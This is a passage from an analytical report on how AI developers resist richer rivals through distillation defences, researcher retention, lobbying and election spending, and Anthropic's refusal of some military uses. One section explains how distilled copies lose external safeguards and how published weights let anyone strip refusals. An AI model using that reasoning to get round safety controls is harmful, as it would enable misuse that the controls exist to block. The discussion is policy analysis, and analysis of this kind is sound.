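A developer can also avoid selling answers to rivals. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, though resellers get around that policy. Withholding a model from the public works better. Anthropic has not observed any attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use. In June, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, for reasons unconnected with distillation. Uren thinks the government's controls probably would have stopped Chinese labs from distilling the model, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using it.

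Refusing customers can easily cost a developer more in lost sales than the attack costs the rival. If refusing some customers cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would lose about $170 million, over 20 times the list price of everything it says Alibaba took. The ratio of attack cost to defence cost would be about 0.04. Refusing them could still make sense if a rival's copy would cost Anthropic more than $170 million in later sales, or if the model was too dangerous to spread.

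On 28 August OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end access to its models for one customer, the coding app Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would otherwise have been supplying a rival. A company that owns a coding app may be able to see the answers that other developers' models give its users. But cutting off Cursor also makes a competing product less attractive, so copying may not have been OpenAI's main concern. The drawbacks for OpenAI are that it loses Cursor's payments and shows its other business customers that a takeover could end their access.

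A small developer would find such a refusal harder. A customer that pays $50 million a year would account for little more than 0.1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but nearly half of Thinking Machines Lab's. Small developers that publish a model's weights, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, cannot refuse anyone access, because anyone can run the model and collect its answers.

Governments can punish attackers in ways that developers can't. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that sanctions were possible for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. Large attackers may be easier to deter than small ones. Alibaba, as Anthropic pointed out in its June letter, has American investors and operations in the United States, so it has more to lose than a start-up with neither. But Uren doubts that the American government will risk its relations with China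 over distillation. In June the government had prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but it held back to avoid raising tensions.

### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a copied model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. In February it said that copied models were unlikely to keep the safeguards, and by September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. Part of this follows from how distillation works, because a rival cannot copy protections that are outside the model by training on its answers. For example, Anthropic monitors how people use Claude, blocks some requests with separate programs and bans accounts.

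A model's own habit of refusing is different, because a student model may learn to refuse if its examples include refusals. The campaigns mostly collected examples of coding and reasoning, where Claude has little reason to refuse, so the student probably learned much more about solving problems than about refusing requests. The student's developer can still add its own safety training. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to produce training material. Training that teaches a model to avoid criticising party leaders can also teach it to refuse to help with a cyberattack, if the developer wants that.

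The best outside evidence comes from British and American government institutes, which tested Kimi K3 and found that it did not refuse to help with attacks. The result is consistent with Anthropic's claim, since the agencies say Moonshot trained the model partly on Claude's answers. But this is only one model, and Moonshot may not have trained it to refuse. Moonshot also published the weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, whether or not the model learned from Claude.

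A better test would train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, give both the same safety training, and compare how often they help with dangerous requests. Anthropic reports from its own related research that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its September report does not describe the experiment in enough detail for others to check the result. The finding is plausible because general reasoning helps with most tasks, but it concerns what a copied model can do. Whether the model refuses dangerous requests depends largely on its new developer.

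Safeguards against dangerous requests can also make a model's dangerous skills harder to copy, because a model that refuses to carry out an attack gives a distiller no example of one. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's cyber safeguards interfered with its attempts.

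## Keeping researchers when a richer rival bids for them

A rival that cannot learn enough from a model's answers can try to hire the people who built it. Hiring is legal, and the rival needs to pay only the people it picks. Their current employer also has to consider the colleagues the rival did not approach.

### What a counter-offer costs

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and a rival offers 20 of them $10 million more each. Matching those offers costs the lab $200 million. If the lab must also give the other 980 an extra $1 million each to be fair, the total is $1.18 billion. The rival needs to spend a little over $200 million to win, so the ratio of attack cost to defence cost is about 0.17.

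The cost of fairness rises with the number of staff. A lab of 130 facing the same 20 offers would pay $310 million, for a better ratio of about 0.65. But that is over 15% of the $2 billion Thinking Machines Lab raised in 2025, so the smaller lab may still be unable to pay.

The rival can run into the same problem. If it has 1,000 researchers and has to give each of them $1 million when they learn what the newcomers earn, the raid costs it $1.2 billion, and the ratio is about 1. Meta put its star recruits of 2025 in a new lab that, according to The Decoder, worked almost entirely apart from the rest of the company. That may have limited pay comparisons, although the press reported many of the offers.

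Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff that year. According to OODA Loop, he thought matching would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. In the example, matching is worthwhile only if losing all 20 people would cost the lab more than $1.18 billion, or $59 million each. If ten would stay anyway, matching is worthwhile only if each of the other ten is worth more than $118 million.

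### What the rival knows

An employer usually knows its own staff better than a rival does. *Raids and Offer-Matching* (Lazear, 1984) models the consequences. In the model, the employer announces a wage, the rival may bid more, and the two keep bidding until one drops out. Each firm has some chance of knowing exactly what the worker is worth to it.

Suppose a researcher is equally likely to be worth $2 million, $6 million or $10 million a year to either lab. Her employer knows which, but the rival knows only that the average is $6 million. If the rival bids $5 million, the employer outbids it when she is worth $6 million or $10 million and lets her go when she is worth $2 million, so the rival wins only when it overpays. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and Lazear concludes that a rival in this position should not bid.

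A rival that knows what workers are worth will try to hire those worth more than their pay, who tend to be the best. In one of Lazear's numerical examples, a worker has a 0.3% chance of leaving if each firm has a 10% chance of knowing the worker's value. The chance of leaving rises to 7% if each firm has a 50% chance of knowing, and to 39% if both always know.

Outsiders can easily judge AI researchers because many publish their work. Some, like Tulloch, have also worked for the bidder before. Joshua Gross was an engineer at Meta from 2018 to 2022, according to NDTV Profit. Meta probably had a good idea of the two researchers' ability when it hired them from Thinking Machines, so the winner's curse gave the lab little protection.

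In Lazear's model, a worker leaves only if she is worth more to the rival, however rich the rival is. But the same researcher is often worth more to a larger developer, as in the earlier example of saving 1% of computing power. A small lab will therefore tend to lose such researchers even if both sides judge their worth correctly.

Lazear also finds it rational to match outside offers and to pay the staff who receive them more than their colleagues, because an offer gives information about a worker's value. His model leaves out resentment. If the other 980 researchers accept that reasoning, keeping the 20 costs $200 million. Amodei's policy makes sense if they would not accept it, or if he thinks they should not have to.

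### Shares, the law and the mission

Employees who leave usually lose their unvested shares, which they have not yet worked long enough to own, so a rival has to make up for the loss. Most of the restricted stock that Anthropic grants vests over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic also had $98.2 billion worth of stock options outstanding on 30 June 2026, of which $48.1 billion had not vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

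A rising share price strengthens this defence without new grants, and a falling one weakens it. Some Anthropic employees could sell shares at about $26 in April, and the company went public in November at $83. An employee whose unvested shares were worth $500,000 at the April price had $1.6 million at the November price, and a rival would have to replace all of it.

Vested shares don't tie anyone to the company. According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Someone with a $40 million stake who sold the full 45% would receive $18 million at the listing price, and could then afford to leave for almost any reason.

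Contracts do little to keep researchers in California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters. The state voids nearly all *non-compete clauses*, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes to keep researchers, but these work only where the law allows them, as English law does within limits. If a research idea is valuable for only a few weeks, a six-month wait would make it useless to the next employer. California's ban makes it cheaper for large companies to hire researchers away from rivals, but it also lets their own staff leave and start competitors, as the founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines did.

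Anthropic counts its mission, to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, as another defence. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the company says in its prospectus that the mission helps it attract talented people and that all seven founders are still there. It also tries to select for commitment. In *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, Mills (2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Candidates cannot negotiate their offers. But an interview is a weak filter, because a candidate who wants the shares can work out the right answer.

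### What became of Meta's recruits

In 2025, Meta reportedly offered recruits up to $300 million over four years, and Sam Altman claimed that it had tried to attract OpenAI's staff with signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Fifty of the $300 million packages would cost $3.75 billion a year, less than 3% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

Meta also put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) see the investment as a way to hire Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from its safety and evaluation lab. Wang now leads Meta's AI work.

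Some recruits left almost at once. According to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), Meta confirmed in August 2025 that Ethan Knight had left its core team within weeks of joining. Two others, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had left the wider organisation. Tulloch left in September 2026, for reasons that Albergotti calls unclear. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for years, also left to start a company amid tensions with Wang.

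The campaign gave Meta a working lab, which released the Muse models in 2026, and Meta was still attracting people that summer. But it did not put Meta in the lead. In July, Kan and colleagues described the frontier as increasingly a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who kept their staff

Two data companies have compared developers, using different measures.

| Developer | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
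|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The first column comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in a database of over 650 million people. The data cover employees hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire published them in May 2025, before most of Meta's campaign, so they don't show which developers withstood it. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is only two percentage points, which would be three people if Anthropic hired 150 in that period.

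Zeki's figures are more recent. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki probably missed some people in these roles. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

A high ratio of arrivals to departures can reflect fast hiring as well as loyalty. If two labs each lose 100 people, and one hires 2,200 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2. The effect of growth can be removed roughly:

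departures as a share of initial staff = growth rate / (arrivals per departure − 1)

Zeki puts annual growth in these roles at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. That implies yearly departures equal to about 7% of initial staff at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These figures are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. But both data sets suggest that Anthropic loses people more slowly than OpenAI.

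DeepMind has lost some of its best-known people. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

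Zeki also reports that specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6% of its joiners, and calls this a net loss. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, so about 31 such specialists arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind may have lost its most experienced people, but these percentages don't show that it has fewer specialists.

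### Small labs and hiring deals

Thinking Machines has been less able to absorb losses. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because she was exhausted. Two days later, she was reported to have joined OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Tech Times reported that OpenAI also hired Jolene Parish, a security engineer from the founding team. When a lab of 130 people loses a security engineer, it may lose much of its knowledge of its own defences.

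In mid-2025, Meta hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a small lab that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. CNBC reported that Meta had first tried to buy the whole company. Sutskever took over as chief executive and kept the lab independent, but a controlling founder's power to block a sale does not prevent a rival from hiring the lab's staff.

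Large companies have also paid start-ups for the right to hire their founders and chosen staff and license their technology, without buying the companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon made such deals in 2024 with Character.AI, Inflection and Adept, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies*. In 2025, Google reportedly offered a similar deal worth $2.4 billion to bring in Varun Mohan, the head of the coding start-up Windsurf.

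Investors who would lose money if the founders simply left can profit if the buyer pays for a licence, so they have less reason to resist. The remaining staff may be left with a company that has money but no leaders. Such a deal costs the buyer far more than ordinary hiring, but it can bring over a whole team at once, along with the right to use what the team has built.

Paying a large sum does not guarantee that a researcher will stay. Google paid about $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, largely to get Noam Shazeer back, and he left for OpenAI less than two years later. That is over $1.3 billion for each year of his work, though Google also got a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired other researchers from the company.

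### Money or something else

Money explains many individual moves, but it does not explain well which developers kept their staff. Google can outspend Anthropic, yet it lost more people to Anthropic than to anyone else. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, about $6 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI still seems to have lost people faster than Anthropic, which refused to match Meta's offers.

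The nature of the work also matters. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the recent departures were due to rivals' offers of cash and shares, but also to low morale and frustration with Google's place in the race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab but then had to build products. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month delay for some sensitive papers. Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive to work for. In Lazear's model, however, secrecy helps an employer keep its staff, because rivals find it harder to judge how good they are.

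The effect of Anthropic's mission on retention is hard to separate from that of its share price. Staff who turned down Meta in 2025 may have stayed out of loyalty or because they expected Anthropic's shares to do better than Meta's offer. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The comparison with OpenAI, whose value also rose steeply, suggests that expected gains are not the whole explanation, but OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, when its board briefly dismissed Altman, complicates that comparison.

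A lab's prospects probably best explain whether it keeps its researchers. People want to work where research is going well, and their shares are likely to rise there too. The departures from DeepMind also fit this explanation. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the lab's models had lost their top places on public leaderboards by June. Losing its best people may in turn put a lab further behind. A lab's mission also seems to help it keep researchers, and how much it helps will become clearer in 2027, as Anthropic's staff become free to sell more of their shares.

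A richer rival is therefore most dangerous to a small lab when the lab's own prospects look doubtful. Matching the rival's pay may then do little to keep researchers, because the offer is only part of why they leave.

### What a researcher takes along

A researcher who changes jobs cannot legally take the model weights, code, data or chips with her. Trade-secret law also forbids her to hand over confidential methods, but she still remembers what she learned. Knowing which experiments failed may save her new employer months, and courts cannot easily tell that knowledge from general skill. As with stolen methods, how much of her knowledge she can use depends on her new employer's chips and data.

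A researcher who leaves may also take colleagues. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, followed him to Anthropic shortly afterwards. If each departure leads to an average of half a departure more, 20 initial departures eventually become 40 in total. Keeping one person whom others would follow can therefore be worth far more than that person's own work.

Safety researchers who leave a company take with them their judgement about what is dangerous, and sometimes their influence over whether the company acts on it. Anthropic's founders started the company after leaving OpenAI in a disagreement over OpenAI's direction. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned, complaining that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic. Researchers do not always move to the most safety-minded employer. John Schulman, an OpenAI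 co-founder, went to Anthropic that year to work on alignment and left about six months later for Thinking Machines.

SignalFire's and Zeki's figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff, so they don't show which developers are gaining or losing them. Where these researchers work matters even if their total number stays the same. If two developers have ten safety researchers each and five move from the less careful developer to the more careful one, the developer more likely to cause an accident has half as many people to prevent it. Hiring people also doesn't ensure that their safety work continues. In October 2026, Meta ended an arrangement with Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, and a spokesperson said it had not worked out as planned (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

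Recruitment can also put pressure on the developer that loses a candidate. Amodei asks new hires who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies have often then looked more closely at the practice, and that a rival tends to set up a similar team after about five such messages. This is his own account, and he has an interest in it. If he is right, a rival can respond by copying the practice, which may cost much less than outbidding Anthropic for every candidate who cares about safety.

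## Holding a safety rule or a refusal against richer opponents

A rival that copies a safety practice to attract recruits can drop it once recruits stop asking about it. A developer that wants a practice to last can support a public rule, which binds every company it covers. It can also refuse certain uses of its own models, whatever its rivals do. Opponents can block or repeal the rule through votes or court decisions, or make the refusal so expensive that the developer gives it up.

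### Why it is cheaper to block a rule than to pass one

Most American bills have to get through committees and votes in two chambers, and then need the signature of a governor or the president. This makes passing a bill a weakest-link contest, in which the side that wants change has to win at every stage. Suppose a bill has five stages, with an independent 80% chance of getting through each. It becomes law 33% of the time. If opponents concentrate on one stage and cut the chance there to 40%, the overall chance halves to 16%. To make up for that, supporters would have to raise the chance at each of the other four stages to 95%.

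Real lobbying campaigns also fail more often than they succeed. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues examined 98 issues in American national politics and found that 60% of recent campaigns had failed to change policy. They chose the issues at random and followed them from 1999 to 2002, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*. An earlier paper from the project, *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), draws on over 300 interviews and information about more than 1,200 organisations.

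Money made little difference in lobbying. Resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. The University of North Carolina's magazine, UNC Endeavors, reports that the side with more lobbyists, bigger budgets and more donations won only half the time. Defenders of existing policy had a much more reliable advantage. A Cato Institute review notes that they often did not need to mobilise when someone challenged it.

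Money can still matter. Existing policy reflects earlier contests, so rich groups may have won years ago and now only need to defend the result. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a few leading groups could have real influence even if total spending on the two sides cancels out. The earlier study predates super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It is better evidence about lobbying Congress than about a state legislature or an election campaign.

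### The advantage changes sides

A governor's veto can defeat a safety bill even after its opponents have lost in the legislature, as happened with California's SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, pay for outside audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

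A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act also became milder before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The changes lawmakers agreed to included cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

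Baumgartner and his colleagues found that when advocates finally succeed, policy tends to change significantly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly fit this finding. They are among the first American laws aimed at the most capable models, but their supporters got them passed by giving up some of the most demanding parts.

Supporters of an existing law can keep it by blocking repeal at any one stage, while opponents have to win at every stage. Opponents of state AI laws have therefore sought to remove many at once through *federal pre-emption*, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose supporters spend $5 million to pass a safety law in each of ten states, or $50 million in total. If repealing each law would cost opponents $20 million, repealing all ten would cost $200 million. The cost ratio for repeal is then 4, which favours the laws' defenders. If a single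 federal law that overrides all ten costs opponents $30 million, the ratio falls to 0.6.

Pre-emption also needs a change in the law, so it faces the same obstacles. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which does not require a vote in Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it called on Congress to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

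UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the two sides were still arguing over pre-emption after the November elections. The record so far supports the idea that keeping an existing rule is easier than winning a new one. But it covers only a couple of years, and one successful vote in Congress could undo it.

### Who has to pay for a rule

Much of the cost of complying with a rule does not depend on a developer's size. Suppose the required reports take ten people at $300,000 a year each, or $3 million a year in total. That is 3% of revenue for a lab that takes in $100 million a year, roughly the level of Thinking Machines Lab, and less than 0.01% for OpenAI.

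A size threshold can spare small developers this cost. Illinois's SB 315 sets the threshold at $500 million of annual revenue, as California's SB 53 does for its main duties. Thinking Machines's revenue is far below that, and OpenAI's is about 80 times as high. In the example, a developer just above the threshold would pay 0.6% of its revenue, which gives it little reason to stay below.

Thresholds also make a rule easier to pass, because exempt companies have less reason to fight it. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab with few customers can publish the weights of a very capable model, and a revenue threshold would exempt it. Opponents can then argue that the rule covers the wrong developers, as Newsom did about a different threshold when he vetoed SB 1047.

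When a practice becomes compulsory, a developer that already follows it spends little to comply, while its rivals may have to hire people and change how they work. Anthropic had published a safety policy two years before SB 53 required one. Its support for the law may be sincere, but the law also removes any advantage that rivals gained by doing less.

### What the 2026 campaign money bought

Companies and investors can also try to change who makes the rules. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. It says it raised $125 million that year (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The Brockmans' donations were personal,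 so the contest was not simply between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic funded the other side directly, pledging $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which supports stricter oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million was about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July but would have been about 40% of Thinking Machines' revenue, so a small lab would have to rely on others to pay for this kind of contest. Meta announced plans to spend $65 million on state-level races through its own groups.

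NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two networks' results. Two races were still undecided when it appeared.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

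Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, but those rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to HR NEWS, citing The Intercept. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

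The Bores primary is the clearest test. Bores, a New York state assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June, although his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. One race is not enough to establish how much money matters, but this one fits the earlier finding that the side with the bigger budget does not reliably win.

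Defeating Bores did not repeal his law, but it may have discouraged other lawmakers from writing similar ones, which could be a cheap way to block rules. If the $8 million campaign against him persuaded 20 lawmakers not to sponsor a safety bill, it cost $400,000 per bill. However, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First, so lawmakers deciding whether to sponsor a bill have examples of sponsors winning as well as losing. Public opinion may also matter more than either network's spending. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

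### The uses Anthropic refused

A developer can refuse a use without winning any votes, but it must bear the consequences. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested such a refusal against an opponent far richer than any developer. The department was a customer, but Anthropic's rivals stood to gain from the outcome.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions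 but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see the department's requests, alter the model or switch it off. The limits were promises in a contract, so defending them meant refusing to sign a contract without them.

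On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would declare the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

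Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

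### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so losing it was a small part of the threat. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers asked what the designation meant for them.

A $3 billion loss would have been about a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Two weeks before it refused, the company had announced a $30 billion funding round, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, which was more than enough to cover such a loss. By the end of July, its revenue had grown so much that the same loss would have been less than 5% of the annualised figure. In November it raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public.

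For a small lab with revenue of $100 million a year, half of it from defence contractors, the same penalties could have meant laying off much of its staff or closing. Refusing is easy at first but may be impossible to keep up, so a small developer's best protection may be to avoid depending on one large customer.

Judge Rita Lin reduced the cost to Anthropic on 26 March by temporarily blocking the president's and Hegseth's measures before most of the feared losses could occur. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Such support may help a developer keep its own staff while it holds out, but it does not replace lost sales.

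### Two laws and two courts

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately.

| Law | Court | Ruling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Unlawful (27 August) |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |

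In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering. Two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, but found that the wider penalties had no legal basis.

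The appeals court in Washington held that the department did not have to show that Anthropic had bad motives. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build a model to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

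The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the main argument for the government, that officials accountable to the public should decide how to fight a war and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. That is a good reason to change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. It is a weaker reason for the surviving designation, which stops contractors from using Claude in their own work for the department.

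Seventeen former national security officials have warned that the ruling could discourage other developers from setting their own safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue in a brief that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a ban.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), points out that the government "only had to win once". If Anthropic had an independent 50% chance of winning each case, it had a 25% chance of defeating both designations. Delay also helped the government. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation before it while the case went on, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States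 Department of War*. By 10 September, 90% of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Even if Anthropic later won in court, the department would not have to bring that work back.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

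According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He complained that the company's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which is a broader list than the two uses in Lin's account of the negotiations.

Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's technology. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for the US government. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not say how serious they were or how many had been fixed. A developer is harder to punish when customers can't easily replace its model, at least until a rival matches it.

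### One willing supplier is enough

Anthropic has kept its own policy so far, but this doesn't necessarily protect the wider practice of refusing these uses, because the department can go to another developer. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. As of September, the department was poised to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

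Suppose a customer wants work that any of four developers could do. If each has an independent 80% chance of refusing, all four will refuse only 41% of the time. Even if all four refuse at first, the customer needs to persuade only the least reluctant one. If they would give up their refusals for $1 billion, $500 million, $100 million and $20 million, the customer pays a little over $20 million, however high the other three prices are.

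Accepting work becomes more tempting when other developers refuse it. If four developers share $800 million of work equally, each gets $200 million. If three refuse, the fourth can take all $800 million. A developer that refuses alone therefore gives up its $200 million and may also strengthen the rivals that accept.

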